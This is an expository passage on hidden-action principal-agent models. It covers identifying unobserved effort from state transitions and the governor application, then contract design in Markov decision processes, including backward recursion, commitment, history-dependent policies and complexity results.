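Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, solve this problem for a state that varies continuously, such as revenue. Their method relies on an agent's incentives changing as the end of the relationship approaches, while the effect of his actions stays the same. An executive close to retirement may work hard less often, but hard work still does as much for the firm as before. So if the same revenue this year leads to a different distribution of revenue next year late in his career than it did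 earlier, the difference must come from his choices.

Fix a current state $s$ and suppose there are two actions. The next state is

$$s' = m_a+\eta,$$

where $m_1$ is its average after effort, $m_0$ is its average without effort, and $\eta$ is noise with mean zero. The observer compares two periods with effort rates $w_1$ and $w_2$. For each period $t$ she calculates three quantities from the record, namely the mean $\mu_t$, the variance $\nu_t$ and the third moment $\xi_t$, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean and measures how lopsided the distribution is. With $D=m_1-m_0$, the model gives

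$$\mu_t=m_0+w_tD,$$
$$\nu_t=w_t(1-w_t)D^2+\mathbb{E}[\eta^2],$$
$$\xi_t=w_t(1-w_t)(1-2w_t)D^3+\mathbb{E}[\eta^3].$$

She does not know the two noise terms, but they are the same in both periods, so they cancel when she subtracts one period from the other. That leaves two means, one difference in variance and one difference in the third moment. These give four equations for the four unknowns $m_1$, $m_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$.

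Take effort levels $m_1=1$ and $m_0=0$, and effort rates of 0.8 and 0.5. The observer would see the following, with $v$ and $k$ standing for the unknown noise terms:

| | First period | Second period | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 0.16 + v | 0.25 + v | −0.09 |
| Third moment | −0.096 + k | k | −0.096 |

To work back to the unknowns, she proceeds as follows.

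1. The means and the variance difference give the sum of the two levels:

$$m_1+m_0=\frac{\nu_1-\nu_2+\mu_1^2-\mu_2^2}{\mu_1-\mu_2}=\frac{-0.09+0.64-0.25}{0.3}=1.$$

2. The third moment gives their product. Writing $\Delta$ for the sum and $A_t=\mu_t(\Delta-\mu_t)(\Delta-2\mu_t)$,

$$m_1m_0=\frac{\xi_1-\xi_2-(A_1-A_2)}{2(\mu_1-\mu_2)}=\frac{-0.096-(-0.096-0)}{0.6}=0.$$

3. Two numbers with sum 1 and product 0 are the roots of $m^2-m=0$, so the levels are 1 and 0.
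4. The larger level belongs to effort, by assumption. The means then give $w_1=(0.8-0)/1=0.8$ and $w_2=0.5$.

She needs the third moment because levels of 1.1 and −0.1 with effort rates of 75% and 50% would produce the same means and the same variance difference. Their third moments, however, would differ by −0.162 instead of −0.096.

Once she knows the effort rates, she can also recover the whole distribution of the next state after each action. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the densities she observes in the two periods, the density after effort is $(0.5f_1-0.2f_2)/0.3$, and the density without effort is $(0.8f_2-0.5f_1)/0.3$. The two should have the same shape, one shifted by 1 from the other, so she can check the model by comparing them.

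All this assumes that she knows the moments exactly. Third moments are hard to estimate because a few extreme observations dominate them. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, she needs roughly 20,000 visits in each period to reduce the standard error of the third-moment difference to half the gap between −0.096 and −0.162.

### What the solution depends on

The theorem covers two actions and requires the process to be Markov. The private shocks may affect the agent's action, but they must not affect the next state once the current state and action are given. They must also be independent over time, conditional on the states.

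The formulas are valid only if transitions are stationary. Suppose that the machine ages, so that both levels fall by 0.1 between the two periods, while the agent keeps working 80% of the time. The mean falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the other two moments do not change. An observer who applied the formulas would get levels of 0.8 and 0.7, and would conclude that effort had fallen from 100% to zero. Hu and Xin note that researchers can test stationarity directly when they see the choices, but here the choices are hidden.

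The noise must also be independent of the action, so that effort shifts the average of the next state without changing its spread. This is a strong requirement, since careful maintenance would plausibly make a machine's output steadier as well as higher. If effort cut the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.7 in the worked example (with symmetric noise), the formulas would give effort rates of about 90% and 63% instead of 80% and 50%.

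The method works only if the two means differ, which the observer can check in the data. If they are equal, either effort has no effect on the average or the effort rate has not changed. Finally, she needs a rule for deciding which action is effort, because swapping the labels gives effort rates of 20% and 50%, which fit the data equally well. To settle this, Hu and Xin assume that the next state is at least as likely to exceed any given level with effort as without it.

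The observer needs longer records when agents differ in ways she can't see. If the differences are permanent, four consecutive periods are enough, under further conditions, to separate first the kinds of agent and then their choices. If the differences change over time, she needs five.

When the relationship has no end date, time no longer shifts the agent's choices, so Hu and Xin require another variable that affects the agent's payoff but not how the state changes. In a principal-agent MDP, the payment is such a variable, so a principal could create the variation by changing the contract.

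### Finite sets of states

The additive model makes little sense for the basic principal-agent MDP, which has a finite set of states. Adding noise to a state such as "up" does not produce another state, and an action changes the shape of the whole distribution over next states. Hu and Xin instead use two state variables that both respond to the hidden action. Given the action, the two variables must move independently, and the next value of each may depend on its own current value but not on the other's.

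A second variable helps because the hidden choice can make it correlate with the outcome. The earlier inspector, for example, reports "clean" with probability 0.6 after left and 0.2 after right, whatever the outcome. If the agent goes left 75% of the time, L occurs 70% of the time and a clean report 50% of the time. If the two were independent, they would occur together 35% of the time. They actually occur together 41% of the time, because both are more likely when the agent goes left.

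With two actions and two values for each variable, one table of joint frequencies contains three free numbers, which is too few to determine the observer's five unknowns, the effort rate and four transition probabilities. If she makes a separate table for each of the four combinations of current values, she has 12 free numbers and 12 unknowns, made up of four effort rates and eight transition probabilities.

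Hu and Xin solve the equations by writing each table as a product of three matrices: the transition probabilities of the first variable, the choice probabilities, and the transition probabilities of the second variable. By multiplying some tables by the inverses of others, the observer can eliminate the second variable and obtain a matrix whose eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries add up to 1, are the transition distributions of the first.

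The method needs invertible matrices, so every action must have a positive probability, and the actions must affect each variable differently enough. The eigenvalues must also be distinct. With two actions, they are equal if a change in one variable multiplies the odds of effort by the same factor whatever the other variable is, as with odds of 4, 1, 1 and 1/4 in the four combinations. Odds of 4, 1, 1 and 1 would work. As before, a labelling rule is needed to identify which distribution belongs to effort.

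Independence given the action is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A power cut might both stop a machine and spoil its product, and the observer would attribute the resulting correlation to the contractor's effort. According to Hu and Xin, *Asymmetric Information, Reputation, and Welfare in Online Credit Markets* (Xin, 2019) also uses two signs of one hidden choice, treating default and late payment as separate measurements of a borrower's effort. Xin attributes 78% of the inefficiency in the market to moral hazard.

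If there is only one discrete state variable, the transitions alone don't determine the effort rates. The observer can also assume that the agent chooses optimally, which links his choices in different states and periods through a few parameters. Hu and Xin say that this assumption can identify the solution locally, meaning that no other solution is nearby, though one may exist further away. In their simulations with a two-valued state, the estimated cost of effort averaged 0.33, close to the true value of 0.3, but its standard deviation was 0.23.

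### From choices to costs

Once the observer knows how often the agent works, she can ask what effort costs him. The standard method comes from Hotz and Miller's *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993). It rests on the fact that an agent who usually chooses one action must usually find it more valuable, and that the size of the advantage follows from the frequency if she assumes a distribution for the private shocks. With the usual choice, the type I extreme value distribution, the relation is

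$$\ln\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)}=v(s,\text{effort})-v(s,\text{no effort}),$$

where $w(s)$ is the effort rate and $v$ is the value of an action apart from the current shock. It includes the cost of the action, the expected payment and the expected continuation value.

The last step has no continuation value. Suppose the agent in the left-right example goes left 75% of the time under a contract that pays 2.4 for L and nothing for R. Going left raises his expected pay by 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. The log of his odds of going left is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the extra cost of going left must be 1.92 − 1.10 = 0.82.

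This figure depends on the assumed size of the shocks. If they were half as large, the same behaviour would imply a cost of 1.37. A second payment level would let the observer estimate both the cost and the size of the shocks.

At earlier steps she needs the continuation values, and these too follow from the choice probabilities. With these shocks, the value of being in a state before the shock arrives is

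$$V(s)=v(s,\text{no effort})-\ln\big(1-w(s)\big)+\gamma,$$

where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is a constant. Suppose that doing nothing is worth the same in two states, but the agent works 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The first state is then worth ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6, more to him, because it gives him a better alternative to doing nothing. The observer can therefore start from the last step and work backwards, using his observed behaviour in place of a solution to his whole planning problem.

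The first stage of the method only requires counting choices if they are visible. Hu and Xin show when the record still determines the frequencies of hidden choices. In practice, they estimate everything at once. For each trial set of costs and transition functions, they calculate how often the agent would work, put these probabilities into the mixture equation, and compute how probable the actual record would be. The estimate is the set that makes the record most probable. They approximate the unknown functions with polynomials, using more terms as the sample grows.

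They tested this on simulated agents over ten periods, with a true cost of 0.3 and four different transition rules. With 10,000 agents, the average estimate was between 0.33 and 0.35, depending on the rule. With 100 agents, it was close to 0.35 under every rule, and the estimates varied less between simulated datasets than they did with 10,000. Under the first rule, the standard deviation was 0.002 with 100 agents and 0.023 with 10,000. Sampling error would make the estimates vary more with fewer agents. This may be because the search stopped close to where it began in small samples. If so, those runs are little evidence that the method works on small samples.

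### Governors who cannot run again

Hu and Xin applied the method to 142 US governors between 1950 and 2000. All served four-year terms, and term limits barred them from running again, so they had no re-election incentive to work. The state variable is the logarithm of spending per head in their state, in 1982 dollars. Each year a governor either makes an effort or shirks. Governors value higher spending, effort has a cost, and private shocks follow the distribution above. The cost may depend on the governor's party, whether the governor is in a first or second term, and the share of elderly people in the state.

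In June 2019 Hu and Xin reported that governors were 31% more likely to shirk in their last year than in their first. In their July 2019 version, which covers the same 142 governors, the figure is 42%. The table gives the estimated probabilities of shirking.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All governors, June version | 60% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| All governors, July version | 54% | 59% | 67% | 77% |
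| First term, July version | 73% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Second term, July version | 31% | 31% | 36% | 53% |

The estimated value that governors place on spending also rose from 16.1 to 24.8, and its standard error fell from 7.3 to 0.5. One visible difference between the versions is that the July version sets the mean of the noise to zero, as the theory requires, whereas the June version estimated it at −0.045. The abstract of the September 2020 version (Hu and Xin, 2020) does not mention governors and cites only simulations.

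Much of the estimated rise in shirking comes from the model's assumptions. Payoffs, costs and transitions are the same every year, so for a given level of spending, only the number of years left can change the probability of shirking. Effort pays off through later spending, and a governor in the last year does not care about later spending. The probability of shirking in that year is therefore $1/(1+e^{-\rho})$, where $\rho$ is the cost of effort. It is 50% even when effort costs nothing, because the choice then depends only on the shocks. For second-term governors the estimated cost is about 0.1, which gives the 53% in the table, close to the 50% built into the model. The raw averages also show no steady decline in spending growth. Average log spending grew by 0.048, 0.036, 0.034 and 0.044 over the four years, nearly as fast in the last year as in the first.

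Hu and Xin suggest that second-term governors work more because voters re-elected the more competent ones. They estimate that the cost of effort is 3.2 higher for first-term governors, with a standard error of 0.9, which fits this explanation. But the first-term governors in the sample come from states that allowed only one term, and the second-term governors from states that allowed two. The gap may therefore reflect differences between the states, or second-term governors' experience.

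The hidden choice may also not be effort at all. The labelling rule defines effort as whichever choice tends to raise spending, so a governor who worked hard to cut the budget would be classified as shirking. Anything else that switches spending between a faster and a slower path, such as a change of policy, would look the same in the data. Even the link with spending is weak near the middle of the sample. At a log spending of 6.7, about the average, the published coefficients for the July version predict 6.76 for the next year without effort and 6.73 with it. Rounding in the coefficients could account for this reversal, but effort clearly raises predicted spending only in states that spend much less or much more than average. Where the two predictions coincide, the record provides no information about effort, and the estimate comes entirely from the assumptions about governors' preferences.

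### Other ways to pin down effort

Earlier studies of hidden effort, several of which Hu and Xin compare, used additional information. In a study of a sales force, Misra and Nair (2011) treated effort in each period as a fixed effect, an unknown number estimated along with the rest of the model. In general, a fixed effect can be separated from luck only if several observations share it, because a single good sales figure could be due to either effort or luck.

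Copeland and Monnet (2009) used changes in the threshold of a firm's daily bonus to infer workers' effort. A worker close to the threshold has more to gain from effort than one far below it. When the threshold moves for reasons unrelated to the worker, the reward for effort changes but the effect of effort on output does not, so any change in output reflects a change in effort. Hu and Xin use the approaching last period in the same way, but the bonus gives a more convincing reason for the change in reward because the observer can see the threshold move. The weak point is the assumption that the firm set the threshold without regard to how hard people were working.

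Gayle and Miller (2015) studied managers' pay and assumed that a firm can reach some levels of revenue only if its manager works hard. An observer can use such an outcome in the mixture equation to find the ratio of effort rates in two periods. If the outcome follows 16% of visits in one period and 10% in another, the ratio is 1.6 to 1, because the outcome never occurs without effort. Subtracting 1.6 times the second period's outcome frequencies from the first period's cancels the contributions of effort and leaves the distribution without effort, multiplied by a known factor. The observer still can't tell effort rates of 80% and 50% from 64% and 40%. To do so, she would also need an outcome that occurs only when the manager does not work hard.

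## Contracts set afresh in each state

Suppose the principal can commit to a contract for only one step at a time. She pays what the current contract specifies, but in every state she offers whichever contract is best for her from then on, and the agent knows this. The two parties' plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if both are optimal from every state onwards, including states the parties never expect to reach.

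Such a principal can ignore the past, because nothing that happened before step $h$ affects the costs, rewards or probabilities that follow. Her contract needs to depend only on the current state and step. As Bollini and colleagues point out, this is why Ivanov's and Wu's groups could consider only Markovian contract policies. A principal who threatens the agent has to remember whether he has earned his punishment, but subgame perfection rules out threats she would not want to carry out.

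### What the agent does

Let $U_h(s)$ be what the agent expects to earn from step $h$ onwards in state $s$, with $U_{H+1}(s)=0$ because nothing follows the last step. Given the contracts, his problem is an ordinary MDP, which Wu and colleagues solve from the last step backwards:

$$U_h(s)=\max_a\left\{\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[p_h(s')+U_{h+1}(s')\big]-c_h(s,a)\right\}.$$

The payment for reaching $s'$ and the continuation value in $s'$ enter in the same way. An agent who expects a rent of 0.1 in some state is as keen to reach it as if the principal paid him 0.1 on arrival. In the left-right example, he therefore goes left when

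$$\big[p_L+U(L)\big]-\big[p_R+U(R)\big]\ge 1,$$

where $U(L)$ and $U(R)$ are his continuation values after each outcome.

With two actions, we can treat future rents as a change in the cost of effort. If the intended action $a$ costs $c$ more than the alternative $a'$, payments at this step have to make up for

$$k=c-\sum_{s'}\big[P_h(s'\mid s,a)-P_h(s'\mid s,a')\big]\,U_{h+1}(s').$$

When $k$ is positive, the earlier formula for the cheapest contract applies with $k$ in place of $c$, so the expected payment is $k/(1-1/LR)$. Rents help the principal if effort makes the states that offer them more likely, and hinder her if it makes those states less likely. When $k$ is zero or negative, the agent works without pay at this step. But if $k$ is negative and the principal prefers $a'$, she has to pay the agent to choose it, even if $a'$ takes no effort.

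### The backward recursion

The principal can work backwards too. Suppose she already knows the agent's continuation value $U_{h+1}(s')$ and her own, $V_{h+1}(s')$, for every next state $s'$. In Wu and colleagues' recursion, she does the following for each state $s$ at step $h$.

1. For each action $a$, she finds the cheapest contract that induces it, $p^a$, by solving

$$\min_{p\ge 0}\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,p(s')$$

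subject to, for every other action $a'$,

$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[p(s')+U_{h+1}(s')\big]-c_h(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a')\big[p(s')+U_{h+1}(s')\big]-c_h(s,a').$$

If no contract satisfies the constraints, she drops the action.

2. She calculates what each remaining action would bring her:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[r_h(s,s')-p^a(s')+V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

3. She picks the action $a^*$ with the highest $Q_h(s,a)$ and offers the contract that induces it.

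4. She records both parties' values, which she needs for the step before:

$$V_h(s)=Q_h(s,a^*),\qquad U_h(s)=\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a^*)\big[p^{a^*}(s')+U_{h+1}(s')\big]-c_h(s,a^*).$$

The principal's rewards do not appear in the linear program because they are constant once the action is fixed. The only terms not in the one-shot program are the agent's continuation values.

The recursion solves one linear program for each combination of step, state and action, so it runs in polynomial time. With 10 steps, 10 states and 3 actions, it solves 300 linear programs, whereas pricing every complete plan the agent could follow would mean pricing $3^{100}$ plans.

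Wu and colleagues' result is the solution for a principal who cannot commit, although they present it as the best plan for one who announces all her contracts at the start. The recursion chooses the best contract in each state separately, while a principal who could commit might offer a worse contract in one state to save money in an earlier one.

Yılmaz and colleagues adapt the recursion to an agent who is wrong about the transition probabilities by using his probabilities in the constraints and the true ones in the objective. If the agent in the one-shot left-right example believed that left always gave L, a payment of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, would be enough to make him go left. He would expect to gain 0.09 but would actually break even, and the principal would keep 0.6, as much as if she could see his action. In 20 randomly generated problems with five states, three actions and three steps,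 they found that principals facing a mistaken agent offered higher payments than those facing a well-informed one, but actually paid less and ended up better off.

### The left-right example with two steps

Ivanov and colleagues have the agent play the left-right example twice. The first outcome determines which of two states comes next, and there the agent chooses between left and right again.

Nothing follows the second step, so the one-shot solution applies in both second states. The principal pays 1 for L and the agent goes left, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.5 and him 0.1. At the start, his continuation value is 0.1 whichever outcome occurs, so it doesn't affect his choice, and she again has to pay 1 for L. Her expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and his is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If she paid nothing at the start, he would go right and her expected total would be only about 0.16 + 0.5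 = 0.66. Each further step of the same kind would add 0.5 to her total and 0.1 to his.

Future rents start to matter when the second states differ. If L is worth only 1 to the principal in one of them, paying for effort there isn't worthwhile. She pays nothing in that state and expects a payoff of 0.1, and the agent earns no rent.

| | L always worth 14/9 | L worth 1 after a first R | L worth 1 after a first L |
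| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's rent after a first L | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent's rent after a first R | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Payment for L needed for effort at the start | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Agent's first action in equilibrium | left | left | right |
| Principal's total | 1 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Agent's total | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The principal gains when L becomes less valuable after a first R. She loses 0.04 on the second step but saves 0.09 on the first payment, because the agent no longer expects a later rent if the first outcome is R.

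If L is worth less after a first L, the rent after a first R hurts the principal. Inducing left at the start would cost her 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 on average and leave her with a total of 0.55. She does better by paying nothing and letting the agent go right. Without the rent, she could have induced left for 0.9 and kept 0.64. Going left would also have raised the joint payoff from 0.71 to 0.75.

### Solving for the two parties in turn

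The recursion relies on a full model of the problem. Ivanov and colleagues propose a more flexible method, which starts from arbitrary contracts, for example no payments at all, and repeats two steps:

1. Solve the agent's problem. For every state and every contract the principal might offer there, find his best action if she keeps to her current contracts afterwards.
2. Solve the principal's problem. Given these responses, find the best contract in every state.

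Each step is an MDP with a single decision-maker, so any standard method can solve it, including the learning methods discussed later.

The method corrects the contracts from the last step backward. At the last step the agent has no future to consider, so the first round finds his correct responses there whatever contracts it started from, and therefore the principal's correct contracts too. In the second round he correctly predicts the last step, which makes the contracts one step earlier correct, and so on. Ivanov and colleagues number the steps from 0 to $T$ and prove that the method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds, which is the number of steps. The proof requires the agent's response to every possible contract, because otherwise the principal could not tell what would happen if she changed her offer. It uses no other property of contracts, so it covers any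 finite game in which one player moves and the other sees the move before responding.

Suppose L is worth only 1 after a first L, and there are no payments to begin with. In the first round, the agent expects to earn nothing later, so a payment of 1 seems enough to make him go left at the start, and the principal offers it. She also offers 1 for L after a first R. In the second round, he takes the rent from that later payment into account and would go right at the start despite a payment of 1. She would have to offer 1.1 to make him go left, which is not worth it, so she withdraws the first payment.

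Ivanov and colleagues also state that each round is a contraction, shrinking the largest error in the principal's values by at least a fixed proportion, and conclude that the method is useful even if it stops early. This result is less secure than the bound of $T+1$ rounds. Their proof treats a round as a linear operation, although each round involves taking maxima. It also relies on a converse of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees only that distances shrink under some measure, which need not be the largest error.

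A three-step example shows that stopping early can reduce what the principal earns. It adds a first step to the case just described. Choosing L there is worth 14/9 and leads into that case, while choosing R leads to two steps in which L is always worth 1 and the principal pays nothing. Starting from no payments, the method sets the payment for L at the first step to 1 in the first round, 0.81 in the second and 0.91 in the third, which is the equilibrium value. If the principal stopped after one round and used the contracts she had, she would earn about 0.98. She would earn only 0.32 after two rounds and 1.16 after three. The second-round payment is too low because it is calculated as if the agent still expected a payment at the next step, which the principal withdraws in that same round. After k rounds, only the contracts for the last k steps are guaranteed to be right.

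An infinite horizon has no last step, and the method may never converge. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the principal earns 1.5 whenever the state changes. If the agent makes no effort, he bears no cost and the state changes with probability 0.1. Effort raises this probability to 0.9 and costs him 1 in state one and 2 in state two. Both parties discount payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per step.

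The first round starts from no payments, so the agent expects no future rents. The principal offers him 1.25 for leaving state one, which would induce effort there. In the second round, the agent expects this offer whenever he is in state one, where he has a one-in-ten chance of collecting it without working. State one is therefore worth 0.85 to him and state two 0.40. Leaving state one now means giving up 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.40, in future value, so the principal would have to pay 1.65 to induce effort. That is more than the 1.5 she earns from the change, so she goes back to paying nothing. The third round then repeats the first, and the two offers alternate indefinitely.

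This example has no equilibrium in which the principal always offers the same contracts and never randomises, so more patience would not help. If the agent expects no payments, she gains by offering 1.25 in state one. If he expects her always to pay for effort there, she needs to offer about 1.84 and does better by not paying. Paying for effort in state two costs her too much in every case.

### When the principal can see the action

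If the principal can base pay on the action itself, the problem becomes much simpler. In the two-step left-right example, she would pay the agent only his cost of 0.8 per step, so he would earn no rent. She would keep 1.2 in total, compared with 1 when the action is hidden.

With more steps, she has to compensate the agent for everything he gives up by taking the action she wants, including future payoffs. Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the value to him of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting in his own interest afterwards, in a world without a principal. If $a^0$ is his best action in that world, the cheapest payment for $a$ is

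$$Q^0(s,a^0)-Q^0(s,a).$$

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to an agent who has goals of his own, such as a driver whose navigation company wants him to explore new roads. In one example, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to him and 2 to the principal. A second route is worth 7 to him and 3.5 to her, and her favourite is worth 6 to him and 5 to her. She can get him to take the second route with a bonus of 1, or her favourite with a bonus of 2. Either way he ends up with 8, the same as without a bonus.

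In general, the cheapest bonuses leave the agent's value in every state unchanged. A bonus in one state therefore doesn't affect the payment needed in another, and the principal can compute them all from $Q^0$. Ivanov and colleagues show that, for the same reason, their alternating method needs only one round if it starts from no payments, even over an infinite horizon. They also show that the principal gains nothing here from the power to commit. A threat could only take away rents, and the agent has none. When his actions are hidden, he keeps a rent that depends on the contract in each state, so the recursion has to carry his continuation values backwards.

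The problem that Ben-Porat and colleagues study is nevertheless NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is hard because the bonuses the principal offers across all states and actions must fit within a fixed budget, although they are not subtracted from her payoff. Suppose that chance sends the agent to one of many states, and that changing his action in each requires a certain bonus and brings her a certain benefit. Choosing which states to spend the budget on is then the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. In a principal-agent MDP, payments come out of the principal's payoff and no shared budget links the states, so she can decide about each state separately. For tree-shaped problems, Ben-Porat and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that does at least as well as the best plan within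 the budget, if she can exceed the budget by a small percentage.

### Ties and jumps

All these solutions assume that an agent who is indifferent does what the principal prefers. Without this assumption there might be no best contract. In the one-shot left-right example, the principal would want to pay just over 1 for L, and there is no smallest number above 1. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) uses the same assumption to prove that a best contract exists in a model where the agent takes several actions in sequence.

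The assumption matters because the principal's payoff jumps at the point where the agent changes his action. If she pays 1 for L, she expects 0.5. If she pays 0.99, he goes right and she expects less than 0.06. Paying 1.01 lowers her expected payoff by only 0.009. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023) proves that the best contract lies exactly on a boundary where the agent's action changes. If a contract paid something and the agent strictly preferred the intended action, she could cut a payment slightly without changing his choice, so that contract would not be the best one.

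With more than one step, a small shortfall in a later payment can also change what the agent does earlier. Suppose that in the two-step example the principal mistakenly offers 0.99 instead of 1 after a first L, and makes no other mistake. The agent goes right in that state and earns 0.099 there instead of 0.1. He was exactly indifferent at the start, so this loss is enough to make him go right at the first step too. Her total falls from 1 to 0.51. If she had offered 1.01 for L in every state as a precaution, she would still have earned 0.98.

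Ties on the principal's side can also matter. Ivanov and colleagues argue that both parties' values are the same in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, but this fails if the principal is indifferent between two contracts that leave the agent with different rents. Suppose L is worth exactly 1.125 in both second states of the two-step example. The principal then expects 0.1125 in each state whether she pays 1 for L or nothing, but the agent's rent is 0.1 if she pays and zero if she doesn't. If she pays only after a first L, the rent helps her at the start and her total is 0.70. If she pays only after a first R, the rent hinders her and her total is 0.52. Both plans are subgame-perfect. An exact tie would be a coincidence, but near a tie, a slight change in L's value at the second step can move her from one total to the other.

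## What the principal gains by committing in advance

A principal who chooses each contract as she goes never offers one that is bad for her at the time. If she can bind herself at the start, she can announce such a contract for a state she wants the agent to avoid, which lets her pay him less in earlier states. Her best plan under commitment is called the commitment solution, or in game theory a Stackelberg solution. The agent sees the whole plan before he first acts, then chooses what is best for him. Commitment cannot make the principal worse off, because she can always announce the contracts she would have offered without it.

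### Threatening to pay nothing

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the gain with the two-step left-right example. Without commitment, the principal pays 1 for L at both steps, and the agent earns a rent of 0.1 at the second step whatever the first outcome. Suppose she instead commits to paying nothing at the second step if the first outcome is R. He would then go right in that state and earn nothing. Because he now gets the second-step rent only if the first outcome is L, a payment of 0.9 for L is enough to make him go left at the first step.

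| | Contracts set afresh | Nothing paid after a first R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for L at the start | 1 | 0.9 |
| Payment for L after a first L | 1 | 1 |
| Payment for L after a first R | 1 | 0 |
| Principal's total | 1 | 1.056 |
| Agent's total | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Joint payoff | 1.2 | 1.156 |

The principal's total is

$$0.9\left(\tfrac{14}{9}-0.9+0.5\right)+0.1\times 0.156\approx 1.056.$$

Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 because they value the state after a first R at zero. The free action still produces L in that state one time in ten, so the exact figure is 19/18.

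Threatening to leave the agent idle after a first R saves the principal 0.09 on average on the first payment. She has to carry out the threat one time in ten, and each time it costs her 0.344, the difference between the 0.5 she could have earned and the 0.156 she gets from an agent who doesn't work. If L were worth more than 2.25 to her after a first R, leaving him idle would cost her more than the threat saves. With L worth 14/9, the threat is profitable for her only because it takes 0.1 from the agent, and it lowers their joint payoff.

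### Remembering the route

In the left-right example the principal needs no memory to carry out her threat, because the second state records the first outcome. Bollini and colleagues give an example where she does. At the first step the agent chooses between two routes. One costs him 1/4 and is worth 1 to the principal, and the other is free and worth nothing to her. The routes lead to different states at the second step, where he has no choice to make, and to the same state at the third. There he can succeed for certain at a cost of 1/2, succeed half the time at a cost of 1/8, or do nothing and fail. Success is worth 2 to the principal.

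If she pays $p$ for success at the third step, the agent makes the full effort when

$$p-\tfrac12\ \ge\ \tfrac12p-\tfrac18,$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 3/4. She keeps 5/4 and he earns a rent of 1/4. She could get half effort by paying only 1/4 for success. That would leave him no rent, but she would keep just 7/8.

Under a Markovian policy, the agent collects the rent of 1/4 whichever route he took, so the rent doesn't affect his choice. The principal therefore has to pay him another 1/4 to take the costly route. Her total is 1 − 1/4 + 5/4 = 2, the same as she would earn without commitment.

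Now suppose the principal's contract can depend on the agent's route. She pays nothing at the first step, and at the third she pays 3/4 for success only if he took the costly route. That route costs him 1/4 and earns him a rent of 1/4 later, so his net payoff is zero. The free route would also give him zero, and by the usual convention an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so he takes the costly one. She earns 1 + 5/4 = 9/4. No plan could give her more, because 9/4 is the entire joint payoff, 3 in rewards minus 3/4 in costs.

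The state at the second step reveals the agent's hidden choice at the first, but the state at the third step doesn't, because both routes lead there. A Markovian policy can therefore pay him for that choice when he arrives at the second step, but it can't make his later rent depend on it. The principal has to leave him that rent anyway, to stop him from making only half an effort. A policy with memory can make the rent depend on the route he took, so the same money also gives him a reason to choose the route the principal wants.

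Memory helps the principal even when the state is imperfect evidence of what the agent did. Suppose the costly action leads to the valuable second state with probability 0.9 and the free action with probability 0.1. The agent then has to be 0.3125 better off in that state than in the other, because 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25. Under a Markovian policy, the principal has to pay him all of this on arrival, and she earns about 1.87. With memory, she can pay 0.0625 on arrival because the rent he earns later supplies the remaining 0.25, and she earns about 2.06. After the worthless second state, she does best to offer the contract for half effort. The agent earns no rent from it, so it deters him as well as paying nothing would, and she still keeps 7/8.

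*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* also finds that a committed principal needs history-dependent policies. In its model, each side observes things the other cannot, and the principal influences the agent with information.

### One contract for every route into a state

A principal might still prefer a Markovian policy because it is easier to write down and administer. But Bollini and colleagues prove that, for some constant $\delta>0$, it is NP-hard to find a Markovian policy worth at least $1-\delta$ times as much as the best one. The best history-dependent policy earns at least as much as the best Markovian policy, and they can approximate it in polynomial time.

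The proof uses the vertex cover problem. Given a network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), the task is to choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has a chosen vertex at one end or both. Alimonti and Kann showed in 2000 that even approximating the smallest cover too closely is NP-hard, including when no vertex has more than three edges. Bollini and colleagues turn any such network into a principal-agent MDP:

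- With probability 9/10, the agent starts at a random edge. He can give up at no cost, or move to the vertex at either end. The move costs him 1/4 and is worth 1/4 to the principal.
- With probability 1/10, he starts elsewhere, and chance takes him to a random vertex at no cost.
- At a vertex, he has the same three choices as at the end of the two-routes example, but success is worth only 1.

Two contracts matter at a vertex. Under the generous one, which pays 3/4 for success, the agent exerts full effort and earns a rent of 1/4, and the principal keeps 1/4. The frugal one pays 1/4 for success. The agent then exerts half effort and earns no rent, and the principal keeps 3/8.

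The principal prefers the frugal contract if chance brought the agent to the vertex. If he came from an edge, she prefers to have promised him the generous contract, because the rent covers the cost of his move and she earns 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in total. With the frugal contract, she would have to pay for the move separately and would earn 3/8.

A Markovian policy has to offer every agent at a vertex the same contract. Call a vertex generous if the principal offers the generous contract there. She wants as few generous vertices as possible, but with at least one on every edge. She loses at least six times as much by leaving an edge with neither end generous as by making one more vertex generous, so the generous vertices in her best policy form a smallest vertex cover. With memory, she would avoid this problem by offering the generous contract to agents who came from an edge and the frugal one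 to the rest.

The theorem still allows good approximations. In these problems, a principal who offered the generous contract at every vertex would earn at least 0.475, and no policy can earn more than 0.4875, so she would be within 3% of the best without solving anything. The theorem shows only that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get as close to the best as she likes in every case.

### What Wu and colleagues' recursion computes

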